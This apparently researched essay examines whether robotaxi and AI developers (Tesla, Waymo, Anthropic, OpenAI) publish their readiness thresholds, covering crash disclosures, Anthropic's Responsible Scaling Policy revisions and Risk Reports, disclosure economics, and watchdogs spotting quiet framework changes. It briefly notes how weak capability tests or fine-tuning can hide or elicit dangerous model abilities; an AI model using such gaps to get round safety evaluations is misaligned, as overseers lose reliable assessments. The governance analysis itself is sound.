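Tesla has been much less guarded about where and when it plans to expand. On an earnings call in July 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, named California, Nevada, Arizona and Florida as the next states and said robotaxis would probably reach about half the US population by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). In October the company expected to remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin by the end of the year and to operate in 8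 to 10 metropolitan areas. It made these plans conditional on regulators' approval and on moving cautiously to avoid accidents, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call*.

Musk announced in January 2026 that the Austin cars were running without safety monitors. Data from an outside tracking site did not suggest that this was true of the whole Austin service until seven months later, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese report on the site's findings. On 3 September Tesla said that its cars had passed one million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026).

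A running total of miles driven without a death is not a criterion, and a million miles is too few to show much about safety. Americans die in crashes at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so even a car several times as dangerous as a human driver would probably go a million miles without a death.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that in October 2026 Tesla enlarged its Houston service area into the shape of a rocket, with 34 cars to cover it. Tesla's tests may show that the cars are ready throughout that area, but outsiders have no stated condition to check this against.

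Tesla disclosed its expansion plans, even though they would help rivals decide where to compete, but withheld the conditions for expanding, which would help the public decide whether to trust the expansion. Its thresholds and test methods may still be valuable secrets, but disclosing the plans weakens any claim that it must keep its criteria private to hide them.

### Misreading, with and without the context

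A published number can mislead. If the robotaxi company announced its limit of five stops, a newspaper might report that it accepts five dangerous failures. A competitor might advertise a limit of two but define "unjustified" so narrowly that hardly any stop counts. A company that publishes only its most flattering metric may look better than one that publishes all of them. Defenders of secrecy conclude that criteria should go to people who have the definitions and data to interpret them.

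Tesla's crash reports show how readers respond to a number without context. Robotaxi operators have to report crashes to NHTSA, and for most of a year Tesla was the only one that redacted every description, so the public could see how many crashes it had but not what had happened. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 descriptions, and Electrek printed them in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

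In nine of the 17 incidents, another vehicle hit the Tesla or backed into its path, or a dog ran in front of it. In two, a remote operator had taken over and drove the car into a fence or a barricade. In the other six, the car itself touched an object, such as a chain, an electrical pole or the hitch of a parked trailer. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions, concluded that Tesla had hurt its own reputation by hiding a record that was better than many people assumed.

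Two months earlier, Tesla had still been asking NHTSA to protect its data on eight reported incidents. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), it said the data would reveal how it investigates such events and cause it "substantial competitive harm". This data differs from the crash reports, and engineering data could be worth more to a rival than a paragraph about a pedicab. Still, every other operator had been publishing such paragraphs all along. The episode suggests that the usual remedy for misreading is to add definitions and context, which has fewer drawbacks than withholding the number. This evidence concerns crash reports, though, and a threshold may be easier to misread because it describes failures that the company is prepared to accept.

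### Staged access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic faced a different danger when it decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that it could also help attackers. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries.

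Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives reasons and some conditions for the June expansion. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement does not list, before it got access. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

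These figures measure the benefits of access. The number of people at risk is a reason to give a water company or a hospital supplier the model, but it doesn't show that the model would be safe in their hands. Anthropic did not say what result from the first 50 partners, such as a leaked password or an attack traced to the model, would have made it delay access for the next 150.

For later steps, Anthropic planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers. It would release models with these abilities to everyone only after it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse. It said that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built such safeguards. This is a real condition, and in June Anthropic was open about not meeting it. But "highly robust" has no threshold. A measurable version might require that 20 professional hackers, working for a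 month, fail to get a working attack out of the model. Anthropic may have had such a test internally. Outsiders knew that the company had not met its condition only because it said so, and they will also have to rely on its word when it says it has.

Anthropic would have had better reasons than Tesla for keeping the details private. If it published its security requirements, an attacker would know the minimum defences at some 200 organisations that held the model. If it published exactly how its safeguards had held up, it might show people where they were weak. These reasons apply to the defences and their remaining weaknesses, but less to the general form of a limit, such as the number of hackers and how long they have. Many organisations already follow published security standards without helping attackers much.

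Access to Anthropic's models soon depended on more than the company's own conditions. The US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By late June, Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of customers.

### Review in confidence

A regulator or auditor bound to secrecy can still examine criteria that are kept internal, along with the test method, the known weaknesses and the logs. Supporters of confidential review say this gives the public most of the protection it wants.

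Two California agencies review expansions like Waymo's. The DMV decides where and in what conditions the cars may operate, and sees confidential material of the kind Waymo went to court to protect. The CPUC reviews a passenger safety plan. The DMV approved Waymo's larger operating area on 21 November 2025. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the CPUC's approval in August 2026 also let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

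Anyone could file a protest with the CPUC within 20 days of the January letter. A protester could read the maps, the operating conditions and Waymo's assurance that it completes "a thorough validation process" before it drives in a new area without a human. Because the letter gives no threshold for that process, a San Diego resident who objected to the expansion could not argue that Waymo had failed its own test.

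The DMV's approvals are also much broader than the steps Waymo takes. The operating conditions that the DMV approved in March 2025 already included freeways, but Waymo did not take public riders on them until November. Waymo tells regulators that it may change where and when its cars operate within the approved limits. It therefore used its own criteria to decide when to start carrying riders on freeways, and when to stop in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. If the DMV does not see those criteria, its review is no substitute for publishing them. DMV approval of freeways did not prevent the construction-zone failures, although published criteria might not have prevented them either.

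NHTSA's investigation of Tesla shows how useful confidential review can be. In July 2026 the agency asked Tesla about an internal document apparently called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek (2026). Tesla had already given the agency the document privately. NHTSA believes it bears on what Tesla understood about the weaknesses of camera-only driving in poor visibility, the condition in which the crashes under investigation occurred. Tesla is unlikely to have published such a document, and a published criterion would probably not have mentioned it. But NHTSA's letter to Tesla made the document's name public, so engineers at other companies may now be more careful about what they write down, even for a regulator.

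Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, developers tell the regulator more than they tell the public. Those that sign the code's safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework, and a report on each of their most capable models when they put it on the market. The framework has to define measurable levels of risk and explain which levels the developer would accept. Developers publish only summaries, and only as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office can therefore know a threshold that the public does not, and can ask why a developer changed it.

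In the United States, outside auditors may soon do some of this work. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord they had signed at the White House in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have an agreed standard to apply. Unlike a regulator, an auditor hired by a company also has a reason to keep its client happy.

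Confidential review requires the public to trust the reviewing agency instead of the company. If the agency accepts a lenient threshold because it lacks engineers, or because the governor wants the company's jobs, no outsider can point this out. The agency could reduce this problem, while revealing almost nothing to the company's rivals, by stating that it saw a numerical threshold before the tests, that it thought the threshold was strict enough, and that the company met it.

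### What outsiders infer from silence

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed why buyers should treat a company's silence as bad news, even when the company says there is nothing wrong with what it is keeping private.

Suppose robotaxi companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, the public assumes each has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by revealing its score. Once they do, the average among the silent companies is 25, and those above 25 gain by revealing theirs. This continues until only a company with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain. Companies therefore disclose without a law requiring it, because the public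 assumes the worst of any that don't.

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of disclosure, such as the help it gives to competitors. A company now reveals its score only if doing so raises the public's estimate of it by more than that cost. Let *c* be the cost, in the same units as the score, and let *t* be the score at which a company is indifferent between revealing its score and withholding it. Companies that withhold their scores have scores from 0 to *t*, so the public assigns them the average, *t*/2. A company with score *t* gets *t* − *c* if it reveals its score and *t*/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives *t* = 2*c*.

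| Cost of disclosure | Companies that stay silent | Average score of silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only those at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

Verrecchia's model uses a bell-shaped distribution and a manager with imperfect information, but its cutoff also rises with the cost of disclosure. When disclosure is costly, a company with a respectable score of 55 may stay silent for honest commercial reasons, and the public would be wrong to assume that it is among the worst. But silent companies still score lower on average. With a cost of 30, they average 30 and the others average 80. The public learns nothing from silence only when the cost is so high that no company discloses.

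Outsiders need to know what competitors disclose before they can interpret one company's silence. When Tesla alone redacted its crash descriptions, a drawback of disclosure shared by all robotaxi companies couldn't explain it, because the others disclosed theirs anyway. Tesla might have had more to lose from disclosure, had worse news, or misjudged how the public would react. The descriptions it later released make very bad news a less likely explanation. Few robotaxi companies publish their thresholds, however, so their silence could mean that disclosure would hurt all of them, and outsiders can't conclude much about any one company from it.

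Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that the public knows the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that if a manager might not have the information, some managers with bad news can pass for managers who have no information. A company that keeps its criteria internal benefits from similar uncertainty, because the public cannot distinguish a company with a demanding secret threshold from one that has never set a threshold. NHTSA, for example, had to ask Tesla whether it used a safety case at all, and Tesla's answer is confidential.

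People may also be too trusting when a company stays silent. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this kind of trust in a laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5, could report it truthfully or say nothing, and gained if the other player guessed high. Players with low numbers often said nothing, and on average their partners guessed too high when they did. If riders and city officials make the same mistake, a company with weak criteria benefits from keeping them private even when a competitor could learn nothing from them.

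## Publishing the method and findings without binding thresholds

A developer can also tell the public how it judges readiness, and what it found, without naming a result that would stop it from expanding. Supporters of this middle course think outsiders can learn most of what they need from the method and findings, and that a threshold chosen years ahead will often be wrong by the time it applies. Waymo and Anthropic provide the two fullest examples. In 2025 Waymo published the criteria it uses to approve a deployment, but not the targets. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced most of its published conditions for stopping with public goals and regular reports on risk.

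### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo reviews its cars' readiness before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Its blog post *Safe to Deploy* announced the criteria for these reviews and presents them as the most detailed account any company in the industry had given of its safety process. In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues describe twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

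| Group | Criteria | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Whether staff have looked for hazards and security holes, ranked them by likelihood and harm, and tested the fixes |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users; high-severity crashes | How the software drives, in simulation and on the road |
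| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Whether staff have dealt with bugs, open risks and reports from cars in service |

Some of these criteria measure the car's performance, and others measure whether people have finished a job properly. In collision avoidance testing, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is already watching the danger. Each group of scenarios has a minimum passing score. Under risk management, any risk that staff still rate above "very low" after trying to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline. For pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, reviewers combine the evidence from the other criteria into a qualitative judgement.

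To predict collision risk, Waymo estimates how many collisions per million miles the new software would have at each level of severity. It starts from collisions and near misses in testing and earlier service, and simulates how they might have gone otherwise, for example if a human specialist had not taken the wheel. It then compares the estimated rates with human drivers' rates, adjusted to make the comparison fair. Reviewers also ask how sure they are of the difference, whether the new software is worse than the last release, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

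Without the target, the criterion Waymo published fits at least three rules, which don't all give the same result. Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers on the same roads have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and the company predicts 0.8 for its cars, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 1.5. The cars pass if the rule requires the best estimate to be below the human rate. They also pass if it requires the top of the range to be below the human rate. They fail if it requires the top of the range to be no more than half the human rate, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

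The criterion called impeded progress is about cars that stop or slow down when they shouldn't, or that get stranded, which means someone has to fetch them. Waymo sets target rates for four kinds of trouble:

- stops near roads where traffic moves fast
- delays to other vehicles
- cars that can't finish a trip or accept another, and that staff have to recover away from a depot
- collisions that the stops might cause.

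The targets depend partly on how large the deployment will be. Waymo gives time lost relative to the amount of driving as an example of how it measures these rates. The five-stop limit in the freeway example instead counts stops and ignores their length. On that count, a fleet with one 20-minute stop would look better than a fleet with five 10-second stops, which hold up traffic for only 50 seconds in total.

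Favarò and colleagues publish no target for any of the twelve criteria. They print "X%" in place of the percentage that would show how common a dangerous scenario must be before it gets priority. They refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. They also argue that industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and must first agree on what to measure. That is a good reason for Waymo not to propose its own numbers as a standard for everyone, but it doesn't explain why Waymo can't publish the numbers it already uses.

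### How Waymo approves a deployment

Favarò and colleagues describe an approval process involving three levels of staff. Each method of assessment has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on every release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports, proposes the targets and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and later decides on the release.

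Waymo sets its targets, or reconfirms the old ones, before each round of evaluation. Following this process would prevent its managers from choosing targets after seeing the results, but outsiders can't verify that Waymo follows it.

Waymo usually tries out a new or heavily revised criterion first. Reviewers see its results for information only, and Waymo may later add it to the formal review. Waymo also considers many measures that never become formal criteria, and it separately reviews whether its operations staff are ready, for example to support cars on freeways.

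The Safety Board does not decide by counting how many criteria a release passes, and no criterion takes priority over the others. Reviewers seldom judge a release too risky because of one failing measure, although single events have blocked deployments. An outsider who had every target and result therefore still could not work out what the Board would decide.

The board can also approve a release with limits. It can leave thick fog out of the operational design domain, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. For instance, Waymo might approve driving in the same intensity of rain everywhere but allow fewer miles in a city where it is less sure how much rain will fall.

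A cap on mileage limits the damage from a bad prediction. At the invented rate of 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 5 million miles would have about 4. If the true rate is twice as high, it would have about 8. With a cap of 500,000 miles, the same error would mean an average of only 0.4 more crashes than predicted.

The company would also learn less from crashes. Under the Poisson model, it has a 67% chance of seeing no injury crash in those 500,000 miles if its prediction is right, and a 45% chance if the true rate is double, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two rates. The company also has to look at more common events, such as near misses, before it raises the cap.

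### What outsiders can check at Waymo

Outsiders can look for gaps in the twelve criteria, argue about the metrics, and compare some of Waymo's conduct with what it says it does. Under field safety, the company says it will consider suspending all or part of its service when it finds a new risk, and it restricted freeway driving in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones. After an expansion, anyone can compare the crashes Waymo reports with those of human drivers.

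But they can't check whether Waymo set a target before the test, whether its cars met the target, or whether the board approved a release that missed several targets. They also can't tell how well Waymo predicts crashes without knowing what it predicted. The people who write and review the safety case all work inside the company, as do all three levels of approvers. The team that writes the safety case is independent of the staff whose methods it examines, but the owners of those methods help review it, along with a separate employee who checks it for bias.

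Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in the company's announcement that it wanted to help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" looks like. The paper helps a regulator decide what to ask about, but a regulator can't use it to determine how safe is safe enough, because that depends on targets the paper doesn't include.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic used to publish both its capability thresholds and what it would do if a model reached them. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model that was well short of every capability threshold. It also allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed one, provided that Anthropic had put the matching safeguards in place and confirmed that the model was well short of the next.

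One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The matching AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards had to protect the model against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by most attackers outside governments.

If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as if the model had crossed it. If it couldn't apply the ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If even those were impossible, it would withdraw the model. It also promised to pause the training of equally capable models until its security met the standard.

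Even then, Anthropic kept some details to itself. It treated its list of worrying weapons-related abilities as sensitive, and it set no pass mark for the tests in which experts would try to break its safeguards. It also said in a footnote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

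### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The policy recommends that any developer of a model that could automate AI research make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a powerful state, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself will pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its critical development work, test how its models behave, and publish what it finds. It does not promise to hold such a model back until it can make that argument.

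Anthropic kept some promises about deployment. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. In some circumstances, it will also delay the most capable models, those that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until it can do the same.

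In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI writing in a personal capacity, describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals against which the company grades itself. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met two other goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and writing an internal report on how changing how it keeps data could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with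 more detailed ones. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so the new goals will be a better test of how ambitious the Roadmap is.

By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. The changelog in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the following changes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit |
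| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee Anthropic, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again; required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

The threshold for automated AI research shows why Anthropic finds thresholds hard to define. A model now crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if overall AI progress doubles in speed, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. Progress compounds, so if better algorithms and more computing power together normally bring a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling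 the speed would bring two years' worth, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 also specified that the doubling must be in overall progress. If AI tools greatly sped up progress but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, Anthropic would not count this as a doubling. The threshold matters because it determines when Anthropic's promises to delay apply and when it must have its Risk Reports reviewed.

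Anthropic announced and logged these changes, but a reader may still struggle to tell whether a change made the policy stricter. The old threshold for new biological weapons covered attacks far worse than COVID-19, and the new one also covers comparable attacks, which makes it easier to reach. But the old threshold only required a model to "significantly help" a team of experts, while the new one requires it to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which makes it harder to reach.

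### Risk Reports, redactions and reviewers

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers publicly available models, and models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic must report its test results, describe its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry, and why the benefits justify going ahead.

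The public usually gets these findings with the decision or after it. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis of it. For a riskier model that only its staff use, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

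Anthropic may redact a report to obey the law, protect its intellectual property, keep dangerous information from spreading or protect people's privacy. It must disclose each redaction and tries to give a short reason. At least 200 employees see the full version. Before July, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to see it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions.

An external review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or the Trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive. A heavily redacted report on a model below that threshold needs no review unless the Trust asks for one.

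A full review should tell the public a lot. Reviewers see everything that Anthropic can legally show them, cannot have a financial interest in the company, and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. They can say that Anthropic's reasoning is weak or that the company has hidden too much, as long as they don't reveal confidential material. This is much closer to independent scrutiny than anything in Waymo's published process, but Anthropic has promised it only for models beyond a certain threshold, and Anthropic itself decides which models cross it.

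### Karnofsky's case for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He argues that a public goal improves a company's behaviour when it is ambitious, achievable and clearly good for safety, but that an unachievable goal distorts the company's priorities and its judgement of risk.

Karnofsky's best example of a useful goal is stopping people from tricking Anthropic's models into helping with weapons. Researchers had to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the models' answers. Other teams had to run the classifiers cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure partner companies used them too. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether the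 result was worth the effort, but he believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved it without something like the policy.

Anthropic (2026) makes the same claim in its announcement of version 3.0. But both accounts come from inside the company, and some competitors built similar classifiers, so it is hard to know how much the policy contributed.

The next levels of safeguard worried Karnofsky more. Anthropic had never fully defined them, but many people expected them to include protection against theft by governments. RAND, a research institute, has described the strongest level of such security as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't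 think it should do either while competitors carried on. A company in this position has a reason to deny that its models are dangerous, and may spend time planning for security it can't achieve instead of making smaller improvements.

The risk was also hard to measure. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

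Karnofsky therefore wanted to separate three questions that the old policy had tied together: what would keep AI safe, how dangerous today's models are, and what Anthropic will do next. Under the old policy, an honest answer about how dangerous the models are could force the company to stop. He accepts that a pause by one company might sometimes be right, but he doubts that anyone can specify the circumstances in advance, because so much depends on politics and on what evidence others would find convincing.

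### The critics' reply

Many critics agreed that the old policy was unworkable but still thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for being open about the change but concluded that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He argued that if Anthropic can rewrite a promise when it becomes hard to keep, people should stop calling it a commitment.

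He collected evidence that Anthropic's staff had encouraged a stronger reading. Oliver Habryka, another critic, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked someone for expressing doubt about when Anthropic would pause, calling the conditions "very clear". After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, thought the new policy was better but admitted that employees, himself included, had made the old commitments sound more ironclad than they should have.

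A policy can be a commitment even if its author can change it. Companies keep many promises that they could withdraw, because withdrawing them would do the company some harm. The old policy seems to have worked like this for a while. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025, which it considered a reasonable burden, and dropped the promise to pause before keeping it could have delayed development by years. But the critics are right on their main point, that a promise a company keeps only while doing so is fairly easy won't stop it when stopping would mean a large sacrifice. The dangerous models may well be the ones a company would lose the most by holding back.

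They also object that a report can't stop a release. Anthropic could publish an excellent analysis concluding that the risk is high and still release the model the next day. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but worried about "frog-boiling", in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Suppose each new model is 20% riskier than the one before. Anthropic could truthfully report a modest increase each time, yet after four releases the risk would have more than doubled. If Anthropic had set a limit at 1.5 times the original risk, the third release would have exceeded it. Anthropic promises to assess the total remaining risk as well as the change, so a careful reader could notice the trend, but that would not oblige the company to act.

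Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered that it wouldn't help anyone if his company stopped training models while its competitors blazed ahead. This is an argument against pausing alone, whether or not a policy requires it. The argument is persuasive if a competitor would release an equally dangerous model at about the same time, and much weaker if Anthropic's model is well ahead. The new policy still requires a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, but Anthropic judges whether it has one and has a strong commercial interest in the answer.

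### GovAI researchers' assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke such a promise would attract far more attention than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because a footnote gave it a way out.

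They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the footnote to escape it, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last option. They also value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier developer had given such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, or covered internal models in this way. Their main complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They suggest that it promise minimum staffing or funding for the goals in its Roadmap, and require the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability.

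Since they wrote in March, Anthropic has addressed part of the complaint by letting the Trust demand an external review. Their case for preferring honesty to an empty promise depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the promise. If there was a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would have paused when its safeguards fell short, the rewrite gave up something valuable, and the reports would have to change many decisions to make up for it.

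### Missing numbers and missing consequences

Waymo reviews each release against numerical targets that it keeps private. Anthropic publishes its capability thresholds and much of its evidence, but no longer says it will stop if its safeguards are too weak for a model that crosses a threshold.

Waymo could therefore publish its targets without changing how it makes decisions. It would have to explain why it sometimes approves a release that misses one, and it might give competitors useful information. Anthropic would face a harder choice, because it would have to decide again what it is prepared to give up and for how long.

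The public would also learn different things if either company went ahead despite a weak case. If Waymo's Safety Board approved software that had missed its target for stops on freeways, outsiders would probably find out only when those stops caused traffic jams. If Anthropic released a model without the safeguards it recommends to the industry, its policy would require it to discuss the shortfall in a Risk Report. Outsiders could then call the decision reckless, but the release wouldn't have broken Anthropic's own rules.

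## Whether outsiders catch and punish departures

Publishing a criterion deters a developer from departing from it only if outsiders are likely to notice the departure and can punish it. The best evidence comes from disputes since April 2025 over the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders spotted most of the problems quickly, but they had much more trouble proving that a company had broken a promise, and even more trouble punishing the company.

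### How watchdogs look for departures

The simplest way for outsiders to catch changes is to save a company's policy page at regular intervals and have a program mark every word that differs. A company that overwrites its page can therefore no longer count on hiding the old version. ConductAtlas, a commercial service, saves a copy each day with a hash, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if someone altered the copy later. It then reports the changes clause by clause. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

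Comparing copies works best for small edits. After a complete rewrite, nearly every line is different, and someone has to read both versions to find which promises were removed. Anthropic publishes its own "redlines", which mark the changes between versions. In May 2026 its policy page linked redlines for four of its eight versions, but not for 2.0 or 3.0, the two that changed the most.

A watchdog can also compare a promise with the system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. If the framework requires a certain safeguard for any model rated "High", the watchdog can look up the model's rating and then check for the safeguard.

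Customers can detect some changes by using the product. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used a set of more than 400 social issues to track what models from OpenAI and DeepSeek refuse to write about, and found that this can reveal policy changes the companies never announced. But customers cannot watch the tests a developer runs before a release or inspect the security protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

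Employees are better placed than outsiders to catch departures if they know what the company has promised. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that safety work was so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". A clear public list would have helped with the first problem, knowing what OpenAI had promised.

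Outsiders learn of some departures only because the company admits them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, and leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk from all four was minimal. An outsider who knew the test dates could have caught the delay, but the missing techniques were recorded in an internal report.

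### A missing entry in OpenAI's changelog

OpenAI said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) that it would test fine-tuned versions of its models for dangerous abilities, as well as the originals. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialised data. A model that gives poor advice about growing a virus may give much better advice after fine-tuning on a few thousand laboratory protocols, so tests of the original can understate what a determined attacker could get from it.

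OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped this general promise. OpenAI would now adapt its tests to the access it expected attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". People who have a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own computers. For models that stayed on OpenAI's servers, including its leading models, OpenAI no longer clearly promised to test fine-tuned versions, although it would review a model again if it began letting customers fine-tune it.

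The new framework came with a changelog of twelve "key changes", in which OpenAI acknowledged some of what it was giving up. It would handle the risk of mass persuasion outside the framework and give safety drills a lower priority. The sixth entry, on testing, describes the new text as "more detail" about how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities. No entry mentions the narrower promise on fine-tuning. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described "stronger requirements" for reducing the most serious risks.

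OpenAI published the whole text, but this was still a quiet revision because a reader who trusted the changelog would have missed it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed it. By the next day he had written on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He was happy with the update overall. Euronews reported in *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025) that he thought it better for OpenAI to remove a promise than keep it and ignore it, but wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

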